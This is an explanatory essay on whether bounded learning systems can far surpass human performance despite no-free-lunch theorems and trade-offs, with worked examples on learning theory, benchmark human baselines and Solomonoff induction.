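# Can bounded learning systems far exceed human performance without being optimal at everything?

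## What does it mean to far exceed human performance without being optimal?

A learning system improves at a task by taking in data, rather than relying entirely on rules written in advance. People are learning systems, and so are the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1990s, researchers proved that no learning method beats all the others if every possible problem counts equally, a result known as "no free lunch". Similarly, engineers know that a design that gains in one respect usually loses in another.

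People have disagreed for about a decade about what these trade-offs mean for the future of AI. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in an essay from the same year now on The Intrinsic Perspective, both took them as a reason to doubt that machines will ever far surpass people across the board. Their critics mostly accept that the trade-offs exist but deny that they must begin at human-level performance.

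### The terms

A *bounded learning system*, such as a chess program trained for a month on a thousand chips or a child learning French, learns from data with finite computation, memory, data and time. Data alone never determine what comes next, so every such system also has an *inductive bias*, meaning the assumptions that lead it to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round after 18. Suppose a rule sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is that it sends 0 to 0, but a cubic formula that fits the same three observations sends 0 to 9. Both rules fit the observations equally well, so the preference for the simpler one comes from the learner.

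A *task distribution* is a set of tasks, each weighted by how often it occurs or how much it matters. For a translation service, that might be 70% business letters, 25% manuals and 5% poems. A system is *optimal* on a given task or distribution if no system could score higher on it. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program is optimal against a perfect opponent if it always draws.

An agent can be optimal on average across a distribution of tasks without being optimal on each task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, illustrates this with AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is also incomputable,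 so no bounded system could implement it exactly.

One system *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task in a stated set and better on at least one. For example, a calculator dominates another if it takes square roots faster and matches it on everything else. The *trade-off frontier* is the set of achievable systems that, for a given budget of resources, cannot improve on one task without getting worse on another. A laptop is on the frontier if, at its price, it could gain battery life only by gaining weight. A *generalist* (a system for many kinds of task) that is below the frontier can still improve at everything at once. Once it reaches the frontier, it can gain on a *specialist* (a system for a single kind of task) only by getting worse at something else.

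A *ceiling* is a level of performance that no system, or no system of a stated kind, can exceed, such as full marks in an exam. *Headroom* is the distance between the human baseline, the human performance chosen for comparison, and the best possible performance. If good students average 95 out of 100, the exam has five points of headroom. Chess has plenty of headroom. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) observes that playing far above human level is not computationally difficult, though people can't do it.

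### Three claims and a gap

The dispute runs together three claims that need quite different support.

1. No system is best at everything.
2. Every system on the trade-off frontier must give up some of one ability to gain more of another.
3. Humans are already on or near that frontier for the tasks that matter.

The statement about the frontier is close to a definition, so it gives little information about where human performance lies relative to the frontier. As a toy example, suppose there are two tasks, and the available resources allow any pair of scores *a* and *b* with *a*² + *b*² ≤ 100². The frontier is then a quarter circle. A specialist can score 100 on one task only by scoring 0 on the other, no system can score 100 on both, and every move along the arc raises one score and lowers the other.

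If people are at (6, 8), a system at (60, 80) has ten times the human score on both tasks, though it falls 40 points short of the best possible score on the first and 20 points short on the second. Even a system at (30, 40), well inside the frontier, has five times the human score on both. If people are instead at (60, 80), no system can beat them on one task without doing worse on the other. The arc is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from its shape alone whether people are far inside it or on it.

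Even if people are on the frontier, that doesn't establish a human-scale ceiling. Suppose people are at (60, 80), but the first task carries nine tenths of the weight. Their weighted score is 62, while the best system on the same arc scores about 91. The frontier also depends on the resources available. One commenter on Hoel's essay in The Intrinsic Perspective granted that an efficiency argument might be sound, but pointed out that it would barely limit a computer with ten thousand times the calculating power of a brain. So the argument for a human-scale ceiling must show either that people are near the best score achievable with the resources machines will have, on the weighting that matters, or that machines would stall at about human level for some other reason, such as having only human examples to learn from.

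In the same comment thread, an unnamed reader drew a comparison with speed. Nothing can travel faster than light, but that limit doesn't stop machines from being far faster than humans. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second, roughly twenty times the speed of the fastest sprinter, and light is about a million times faster than the airliner. The reader accepted that an AI must eventually run into trade-offs, but saw no evidence that this has to happen on a human scale.

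Hoel answered that the analogy does not apply because speed has a maximum, while intelligence, like fitness in evolution, has no highest peak. He compared a machine that does everything to a sledgehammer with a corkscrew strapped to it. He also distinguished superhuman ability, which Einstein had compared with most people, from superintelligence, which he took to be close to omniscience. His reply defends the claim that no system is best at everything, as does his original essay, where he denies that anyone could build an integrated system that performs all functions perfectly. Neither the essay's analogy nor the reply establishes how far the peaks are above human ability. Another comment in the thread suggested that there may be no optimal intelligence, only a large class of comparable ones with different strengths, and that the whole class may be far above us.

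Kelly also lists speed among the finite quantities of physics, and asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence is not us. That is a fair question, but we can't tell from finiteness alone whether humans are at the limit.

The speed comparison refutes an inference, but it isn't a forecast, because engineers may stop making progress long before they approach a physical limit. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, recalls that around 1965, after years of steady gains in airliner speed, Boeing's main project was a supersonic passenger jet and the 747 was something of a sideline. Passenger jets today fly at about the speed of the 747. Cost, fuel and noise kept airliners from getting faster, even though they were far below the speed of light, and equally mundane constraints could stop AI from improving.

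### If ability has many dimensions

Kelly raises a different objection, that intelligence is not a single dimension and "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. If this objection works, the whole question is empty. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly adds that machines as a class have long beaten human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

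In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of sorting and weighting them is arbitrary. If one model assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different figure. The two authors also call "human-level" a shifting and vague standard, and arguably an unprincipled one, since it favours whatever our species happens to be good at.

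Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, had already answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing center field in baseball takes many skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league center fielder is still vastly better at it than Felten, because each of them beats him by far in every skill. They dominate him in the sense used above, and comparing players this way requires only a separate ranking for each skill, not a common scale.

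A little algebra shows how far this goes. Write *sᵢ*(A) for system A's score on task *i*, and *wᵢ* for the weight of that task. The weighted score is then

*S*(A) = *w*₁*s*₁(A) + *w*₂*s*₂(A) + … + *wₙsₙ*(A).

If A dominates B, then *S*(A) is at least as large as *S*(B) for any non-negative weights, and strictly larger if any task where A is better has positive weight. Model X and Model Y can give gaps of different sizes, but if both are weighted sums of this kind over the same tasks, neither can rank B above A. The arbitrariness that worries Chilson and Schwitzgebel changes the ranking only when each system is better than the other at some task.

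Machines may well continue to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If so, the question of which is smarter has no answer until we specify the tasks and how much weight each one gets. Anyone who doubts the weights can vary them across the range that people seriously defend and see whether the ranking changes.

Dominance doesn't determine which tasks to compare. A commenter under Felten's post made roughly this complaint, asking whether we understand the components of intelligence as well as we know the component skills of center fielding. If the list includes echolocation, people do not dominate dolphins, which are better at it. Dominance also doesn't measure how far ahead a system is. That requires a unit that is meaningful for the task, such as error rate or hours of work. The lead in the toy case can be called tenfold only because the example came with a scale.

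The vagueness of "human-level" matters less when systems score far above or below people than when they score about the same. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares the term to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers cannot say at which step they enter or leave it, but it makes sense to plan for being inside it, and later they can all agree that they are above it.

### Which humans, with what tools?

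Even in a careful comparison, whether a machine exceeds human performance can depend on which people it is compared with. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and do the same tasks under the same instructions and with the same access to tools. For each of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, they would measure the share of the sample that the machine outperforms. Outperforming the median of that sample is a much lower standard than the top level of a scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), where "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans.

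Genewein and colleagues set an even higher bar. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence, in their sense, must at least reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The date matters because better tools make people more capable, and without a cut-off the experts could in principle win by building a superintelligence first.

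A system can outperform every member of a group and still lose to the group. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses an economic model with invented numbers to show how a group can outperform its best member. A coder has skill 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The work needs both skills, so the model combines them by the harmonic mean, 2/(1/*x* + 1/*y*), which gives more weight to the weaker skill. Either person alone scores 1.8. Together they average 5 on each skill and score 5. A machine with skill 3 at both would score 3, which beats either person alone but loses to the pair.

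Real tests have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (2025) describes a contest on a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Around forty strong students and subject specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, more than the average team (19%) but less than all the teams combined (35%), so whether it outperformed the humans depends on which figure is used. The lower figure is probably too low, because no team had a specialist in every field, and the higher one gives people eight attempts to the model's one. Epoch AI estimated that the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark was between 30% and 50%. Models have since exceeded that range. Digital Applied (2026) reports about 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the hardest tier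 of a revised version, which Epoch AI issued after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, fully specifies its human baseline. At least two experts attempt each task with the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI under test, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. The baseline combines the best human attempt at each task, so perhaps no single expert could match it across all tasks.

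Such detail is rare. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and how much time they had. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit.

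## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The no-free-lunch theorems are the best-known mathematical proofs that no system is best at everything. They prove that all learners, or all search methods, perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts the same, including the vast majority that have no pattern. The proofs are short enough to check by hand, which makes it easier to see whether they could limit machines to roughly human performance.

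### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a learner trains on some inputs with their correct outputs, then predicts the outputs for other inputs. The *target function* is the unknown rule that links inputs to outputs. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learners by their error on inputs outside the training data. Loosely speaking, for any two learners A and B, A has the lower expected error on as many targets as B does.

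Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version by counting. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs. A target function is then a list of *n* outputs, so there are *k*ⁿ possible functions. Data on *m* inputs fix *m* entries and leave the other *n* − *m* free, so *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For any unseen input and any output *y*, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions have *y* at that input, because requiring *y* there fixes one more entry. That number is the same for every *y*, so any prediction the learner makes for that input is right for exactly one in *k* of the functions that fit the data.

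In the earlier example of a rule on the numbers 0 to 18, the three observations leave 16 entries free, so 19¹⁶ rules fit, or about 288 quintillion. Of these, 19¹⁵ (about 15 quintillion) send 0 to 0, and the same number send it to each of the other 18 values. Someone who starts out thinking every rule equally likely therefore gives each value a probability of 1/19 both before and after seeing the data, so they have learned nothing from the observations about where the rule sends 0.

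Choosing from a small family of rules doesn't solve this. By a standard result of learning theory, a learner that picks from a small family probably won't do much worse on new data than on old, but we can't tell from a family's size whether it contains the target. The straight-line rules *ax* + *b* form a family of 361, and so do the rules *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*, which include the cubic that sends 0 to 9. A learner does badly if it uses the cubic family when the target is the straight line, or the straight-line family when the target is the cubic.

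A smaller case, which can be written out in full, has four inputs, each labeled 0 or 1. The learner sees the first three labels. The majority rule predicts whichever label appears more often among those three, and the minority rule predicts the other.

| Labels seen | Targets that fit | Majority rule predicts | Minority rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0000, 0001 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0010, 0011 | 0 | 1 |
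| 010 | 0100, 0101 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0110, 0111 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1000, 1001 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1010, 1011 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1100, 1101 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1110, 1111 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, each rule is right for one target and wrong for the other, so both rules score 8 out of 16. Any other column of predictions would also score 8.

The tie depends on the uniform weights. Suppose 0000 and 1111 together get half the weight, and the other 14 targets share the rest equally. The majority rule is then right 71% of the time and the minority rule 29%.

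The result also depends on scoring the learner only on inputs it has not seen. If seen inputs counted, a learner that memorises three of four labels and guesses the fourth would get 3.5 right on average across all targets, while one that ignores the data and tosses a coin would get 2. Leaving out seen inputs makes little difference for a task like recognising photographs, where the same input hardly ever comes up twice, but in a small domain memorisation alone can raise the score a lot.

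The tie also depends on how errors are scored. It holds when a prediction is simply right or wrong, but in a 1995 working-paper version, Wolpert noted that some learners do better than others on average if the penalty is the square of the error. For example, if the outputs are 0, 1 and 2, always guessing 1 has an average squared error of 2/3, while always guessing 0 has one of 5/3. Guessing 1 does better because it is in the middle of the range, which requires no information about the target.

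The theorem applies even to methods that scientists regard as good practice. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, checks which of several learners predicts it best, and uses that one. Anti-cross-validation uses the one that predicts it worst. Both procedures turn data into predictions, so the theorem implies that neither is better on average. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concedes that it is difficult to produce targets on which anti-cross-validation wins, though there must be as many of them as targets on which it loses when each win is weighted by its size. Wolpert adds that nobody has formalised the assumption about the world that would justify cross-validation, though it is undisputed.

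### Can experience supply the missing bias?

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that it is circular to expect simple rules to work on the next problem because they worked on past ones. If each of the *k*ⁿ possible targets is given a number, a series of problems is itself a function from a problem's place in the series to the number of its target. Solving some of the problems reveals some values of this larger function but leaves the next value as open as before. For example, if a thousand four-input problems in a row all had the target 0000, then 0000 would come next in one in sixteen of the possible series that begin this way, the same share as 0110.

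Evolution doesn't get round the difficulty. In their toy model, each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed rule that maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The creatures face one number each day, and only those whose rule returns it unchanged survive. If every rule is equally common at the start, one creature in 6,859 survives the numbers 4, 8 and 11. All the survivors have perfect records, yet only one in 19 of them survives a new number on the fourth day. For selection to produce creatures that generalise, the starting population must already favour suitable rules. The three researchers propose starting with a bias towards short programs, known as Solomonoff induction.

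This corollary means that a learner, whether human or machine, can't use its past record to justify its bias without already assuming that the past is a guide to the future, a problem that goes back to David Hume. The corollary is not evidence that learners fail in practice. Brains and neural networks both have biases that often work.

### Searching for a good option

In a search problem, the data come from testing options one at a time rather than from a training set. An engineer, for example, tests a wing shape and uses the results so far to choose the next one. The *objective function* gives each option its value. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that if the numbers of options and possible values are finite, any two search algorithms have the same average performance over all possible objective functions. Performance here can be any measure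 that depends only on the values found so far.

Suppose three boxes, A, B and C, each contain 0 or 1, and the searcher opens boxes until finding a 1. The table shows how many boxes the searcher opens, which is three if none contains a 1.

| Contents of A, B, C | Opening A, then B, then C | Opening C, then B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 |
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
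| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The two orders give different results on four of the eight functions but still tie overall. When all eight count equally, an unopened box is as likely to contain a 1 as a 0, whatever the opened boxes contained. Each new value is therefore like a fair coin toss, whichever box the searcher opens next. For the same reason, a method that always moves towards higher values finds the highest one no sooner, on average over all functions, than a method that always moves towards lower values.

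Two algorithms with the same average performance need not win equally often. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm can beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and never lose by more than a small margin, as long as it loses on enough functions to make the averages equal.

The theorems count only distinct evaluations. A searcher that opens A, then A again, then B and C would need 2.25 looks on average rather than 1.75, because the repeat is wasted whenever A contains a 0. Whitley (2004), in *New Insights about No Free Lunch*, notes that methods that concentrate on promising regions tend to return to the same points, so they do worse on average than going through the options in order when repeats are counted. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) also shows that the theorem's conditions fail for algorithms that revisit points.

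The theorem proves a tie only between searchers that make the same number of evaluations, regardless of how long they take. Opening one box finds a 1 in four of the eight functions, and opening two does so in six. A machine that opens two boxes while a person opens one will therefore do better, even with every function counted equally.

### When the tie breaks

Wolpert describes the uniform average over problems as a tool and denies that it is meant to describe the world. An algorithm's expected performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it is used on. If only the functions 100 and 110 occur, equally often, then opening A first takes one look and opening C first takes 2.5 on average. By the same reasoning, Wolpert and Macready attribute the success of route-planning algorithms to years of research that fitted them to the kinds of route problem people care about.

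Search algorithms can tie even if the weights aren't uniform. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, for a set of equally weighted functions, all search algorithms tie if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the options always gives a function in the set. The functions 100, 010 and 001 form such a set, and every order of opening boxes needs two looks on average. Without 001, the set is no longer closed. Opening the boxes in the order A, B, C then takes 1.5 looks on average, and the order C, A, B takes 2.5.

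Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended this to unequal weights. The tie holds if and only if functions that differ only by a shuffle of their inputs are equally probable. For example, functions with one 1 can be ten times as probable as functions with two, as long as functions with the same number of 1s, such as 100, 010 and 001, are equally probable. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that Wolpert and Macready's uniform distribution is a special case of this condition.

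Few sets of problems satisfy the condition of being closed under permutation. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of binary functions on three points do, and only 31 of 65,535 on four points. But nobody chooses real problems by drawing sets at random, so their argument about neighbouring options is more persuasive. The height of the ground, for example, changes by a limited amount from one step to the next, and shuffling the squares of a map would create cliffs that no real landscape has. Igel and Toussaint prove that a set of functions defined by a limit on steepness, or on the number of local low points, is not closed under permutation as long as the limit excludes at least one function.

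Breaking the condition may not achieve much. It guarantees only that some pair of algorithms will differ on some measure, and the measure in Igel and Toussaint's proof is contrived, since an algorithm scores 1 if it finds one exact sequence of values and 0 otherwise. Wolpert and Macready warn that knowing problems have some structure is no reason to prefer a particular algorithm, because the algorithms tie again when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. To benefit from structure, a designer has to know what it is and build it into the algorithm, or be lucky.

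Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, checked the tie by computer for all 16 binary functions on four points and all 24 fixed orders of searching them. A search scored 1 if it found the minimum on its first try and 0 if it found it only on the last. The results for the full set matched the theorem. When Sroka made new test problems by adding and subtracting the original functions, some search orders became consistently better than others. Mathematicians would expect this, but it shows that fairly innocuous changes to a benchmark can determine which method performs best.

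*Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) proves a no-free-lunch theorem for data that are not uniformly distributed. The number of examples needed for successful learning grows with the exponential of the data's Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. That exponential is a thousand for data spread equally over a thousand possibilities, and smaller if a few of them account for most of the probability. The requirement depends on the data rather than the learner's design, so it gives no reason to think that learning gets harder just above human level.

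### The exception for self-play

In self-play, a program trains by playing both sides of a game and then uses its best strategy against a new opponent. Wolpert and Macready proved in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) that some methods of self-play are better than others even on average over all possible games.

In their example, the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every combination gives the champion a payoff of ½ or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff tables. The opponent always chooses the most damaging reply, so a move is worth the lower of its two payoffs. Suppose that in training, move 1 has yielded ½ against one reply and move 2 has yielded 1 against one reply. Move 1 is then worth exactly ½. Move 2 is worth ½ or 1, depending on the reply not yet tried, and its average worth is ¾ over the four tables that fit these results. Choosing move 2 is therefore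 better on average and can't be worse.

The search theorem does not apply here because it requires a score that depends only on values found during the search. The champion's score also depends on replies that the opponent can make but training may have missed.

How the program trains also matters. Suppose there are as many moves as replies, and payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the number of replies is large, a program that tries every reply to a single move has an expected worst-case payoff about 37% higher than an untrained program's. One that tries a single reply to each of many moves gains very little. However, these expected payoffs are all close to zero in that limit, and the advantage comes from avoiding moves already known to be bad. Training reveals nothing about the payoffs not yet seen. So the exception refutes the slogan that all methods tie over all problems, but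 it can't explain why a program plays chess well, which depends on chess having patterns to learn.

Wolpert and Macready add that in typical biological coevolution, where species adapt to one another but no champion goes on to a final contest, all algorithms again perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

### People score at chance too

The learning theorem applies to people as well as machines, so it gives no support for a human-scale ceiling. A person asked for the fourth label in the four-input example will be right for 8 of the 16 targets, however long they think and however many colleagues they consult. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the general result that, if all probability distributions count equally, guessing at random does as well on new data as any classifier. Under that uniform average, the human baseline and the best possible score are both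 equal to a coin toss, so the theorem doesn't rank people above machines or any learner above another.

People do much better than chance on real tasks, so those tasks must be distributed in a way that suits human biases, and the uniform average doesn't describe them. Under a non-uniform average, the theorem allows one learner to be better than another, but it doesn't imply that people must be the best learners or that machines will surpass them. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that machines can't exceed human performance has to assume a uniform average when judging machines and a non-uniform one when judging people.

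The theorem implies a trade-off, but it may not affect performance on real tasks. *Statistical Learning Theory* illustrates the trade-off with two curves of performance across all possible distributions. The curve for a general-purpose classifier is moderately high everywhere, the curve for a specialised one has a high peak and is lower elsewhere, and the areas under the two are equal. Almost all of these distributions are noise, so one curve could lie above the other over the entire range that contains real tasks. The illustration therefore doesn't show that generalists and specialists in the world of work must face the same trade-off. In the four-input example, the majority rule beats the minority rule on both 0000 and 1111. If those are the only targets that ever occur, the majority rule does better on every target that occurs, even though it loses on others.

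### "General learning" in 2026

The theorem is still used against claims about general AI. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies it to the idea that an artificial general intelligence is a system that can learn any task from data. Every learner has the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all targets, so a learner that does well on some tasks must do badly on others. Majumdar concludes that there is no general learning independent of a task distribution.

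If "any task" is meant literally, the objection is correct, given the theorem's assumptions about scoring. No system can learn to predict fair coin tosses, for example. The objection also supports a sound recommendation, that anyone who calls a system general should state the task distribution and the resources.

The paper's own theorems on this point are modest. To prove that generality is relative, Majumdar takes one task that an agent does well and another that it does badly, then compares a distribution that puts all the weight on the first task with one that puts it all on the second. The agent counts as general under the first distribution but not the second. This would be true of any agent with a weakness, including every human being, and Majumdar remarks that people don't satisfy any formal notion of generality either.

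The proof that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy generality doesn't work for every definition of generality. If the definition allows an agent to fail on 5% of tasks, the proof has to give more than 5% of the weight to a task that the agent fails, which is not an arbitrarily small change.

Majumdar also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average score under any weighting equals its score on its weakest task. The weakest score therefore limits the average an agent can guarantee, but the theorem doesn't limit how high that score can be. A system that scored 0.99 on its worst task would average at least 0.99 under every weighting, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a system, whether people score 0.98 on those tasks or 0.3.

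## Why can one learner beat another across most real tasks?

Real tasks have patterns, so a learner whose inductive bias suits common kinds of pattern can beat another on most of these tasks without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorems. But the theorems don't specify how much worse a learner has to do on some tasks to do well on a wide range of others. If that loss is small, one system could be far ahead almost everywhere, but if it is large, a machine that far exceeds people at most things should be conspicuously bad at the rest.

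François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that the theorems rule out general intelligence, because no algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. He was arguing against the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. He wrote that a Go program is specialised for Go, an octopus for being an octopus and a person for being human, and asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

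Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He granted that people would be helpless in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but pointed out that ours isn't like that. In our universe, some problems are more general than others. People can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, though neither evolved there, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for human learning to work there too.

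Yudkowsky made the point more precise with four ways of predicting a series of coin flips, where the coin may be biased or may even follow a pattern:

- A fixed guess gives heads a probability of 0.73 every time.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *t* + 2) after *h* heads and *t* tails. It starts at 1/2, and after four heads and no tails it reaches 5/6.
- A person can also spot patterns in the order of the flips, such as heads, tails, tails, over and over.
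- Solomonoff induction, an idealised method described below, considers every pattern that a computer program can produce.

He ranked them in this order by how wide a range of patterned sequences they predict well. The ranking is informal, and a broader predictor can still do worse than a narrower one on some sequences. For example, a person without a calculator would probably estimate a coin's bias less accurately than Laplace's rule does.

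### The price of breadth

For predictors that follow a formula, we can calculate how much accuracy they lose by handling a wider range of problems. A common measure is *log loss*, which is log₂(1/*p*) bits when the predictor gave probability *p* to what then happened. The loss is 0 bits for an outcome predicted with certainty, 1 bit for one predicted at 1/2, and 2 bits for one predicted at 1/4. Always guessing 50-50 therefore gives a total loss of exactly 1,000 bits over 1,000 coin flips.

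To find the cost of Laplace's rule, multiply its successive probabilities. The sequence heads, heads, tails gets 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. In general, a sequence of *n* flips with *h* heads gets *h*!(*n* − *h*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever the order, so the total cost in bits is

log₂(*n* + 1) + log₂ C(*n*, *h*),

where C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to arrange *h* heads among *n* flips. For 1,000 flips, log₂(1,001) is 9.97. With 730 heads, log₂ C(1,000, 730) is 836.33, which makes 846.3 bits in all. With 500 heads, log₂ C(1,000, 500) is 994.69, which makes 1,004.7.

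| 1,000 flips | Always 50-50 | Always 0.73 for heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 heads | 1,000 | 841.5 | 846.3 |
| 500 heads | 1,000 | 1,171.5 | 1,004.7 |
| 70 heads | 1,000 | 1,788.5 | 371.6 |
| 1,000 heads | 1,000 | 454.0 | 10.0 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 1,000 | 1,409.7 | 923.7 |
| Average over all sequences | 1,000 | 1,171.5 | 1,003.9 |

The fixed guess beats Laplace's rule by only 4.8 bits on the coin that suits it, which lands heads 730 times, and loses by about 1,417 bits if the coin lands heads 70 times.

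On sequences that look like a fair coin, Laplace's rule loses to 50-50, but never by more than 4.7 bits. It beats 50-50 on only about 1% of all possible sequences, those with at most 459 heads or at least 541, but there it can win by up to 990 bits. If every sequence counts equally, 50-50 is the best predictor and beats Laplace's rule by 3.9 bits on average. They don't tie exactly because log loss also penalises misplaced confidence. So Chollet's premise is correct here, but anyone who expects even a few lopsided coins should still prefer Laplace's rule. Yudkowsky's own summary was that generality may have a drawback, but not a large one.

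A broad learner is at a greater relative disadvantage when data are scarce. Over ten flips with seven heads, the fixed guess loses 8.8 bits, 50-50 loses 10 and Laplace's rule loses 10.4. Laplace's rule allows for many possible coins, and ten flips are too few for its learning to make up for that. Yudkowsky likewise notes that built-in knowledge of the coin matters if the first few flips are important to survival.

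### Every pattern a program can produce

Laplace's rule misses the repeating pattern in the table because it ignores order. A designer can fix this by mixing predictors, for example with a weight of 1/2 on 50-50, 1/4 on Laplace's rule, and 1/4 on a predictor that always expects heads, tails, tails. The mixture's probability for any sequence is the weighted sum of the three predictors' probabilities. Its log loss on the repeating pattern is 2 bits, compared with 923.7 for Laplace's rule, and its loss on any sequence is at most 1 bit more than that of 50-50.

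A learner's *regret* relative to a rival is its total loss minus the rival's on the same data. If a mixture gives weight *w* to some predictor, the probability it assigns to any sequence is at least *w* times the probability that predictor assigns. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's regret relative to that predictor is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, however long the sequence. For example, a mixture of a million equally weighted predictors never has more than 20 bits of regret relative to the best of them. Because the weights can't add up to more than 1, including more predictors means giving some of them smaller weights, which raises the limit on regret relative to those predictors.

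Ray Solomonoff took the idea to its limit in 1964 by mixing every possible program. In *Solomonoff induction*, each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, gives the probability of a sequence *x* as

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum is over programs *p* whose output starts with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. This is the chance that a computer's output will start with *x* if coin flips supply its program. To predict the next symbol, compare *M* for the sequence so far with *M* for the same sequence plus each candidate.

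If a 1,000-bit program predicts some data well, Solomonoff induction's total log loss on that data is at most about 1,000 bits higher than the program's. Over a million predictions, that averages a thousandth of a bit each. The method therefore predicts nearly as well as the best computable predictor on every sufficiently long sequence, and nobody has to know in advance which predictor that will be. However, it is incomputable, because no procedure can determine in general which programs will keep producing output and which will run forever without producing any more.

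### What a specialist knows in advance

Even Solomonoff induction can lose to a specialist that starts with the right background knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of AIXI, the idealised agent from the first section, which uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions. A self-driving car operated by AIXI would be unsafe to ride in because AIXI would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's car software would drive much better but do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

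Ebtekar and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a specialist can get ahead. They give the generalist access to a body of information *q*, which might include everything on its own disks and on the internet. Let *x* be the data to predict and *p* the rival's code. Then

regret of the generalist ≤ *I*(*p* : *x* | *q*) + a constant.

Here *I*(*p* : *x* | *q*) is the number of bits the rival's code would save the generalist in predicting *x*, given that the generalist already has *q*. The constant depends only on the reference computer. In plain terms, the rival's lead is limited to the information its code contains about the data beyond what the generalist already has.

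If the generalist had the rival's code, it would do at least about as well as the rival, because one of the programs in its mixture runs that code. So the rival's lead over a generalist without the code can't be much larger than the amount the generalist would improve if it were given the code.

A program that contains next year's sports results will predict them better than any forecaster who doesn't have them. Adding a billion random digits to a program won't improve its predictions, because the digits are unrelated to the results. A forecaster without the results can't expect to generate the missing information either. The same researchers prove that a process that takes *r* bits to describe, even one that uses random numbers, produces on average at most about *r* bits of new information about the data.

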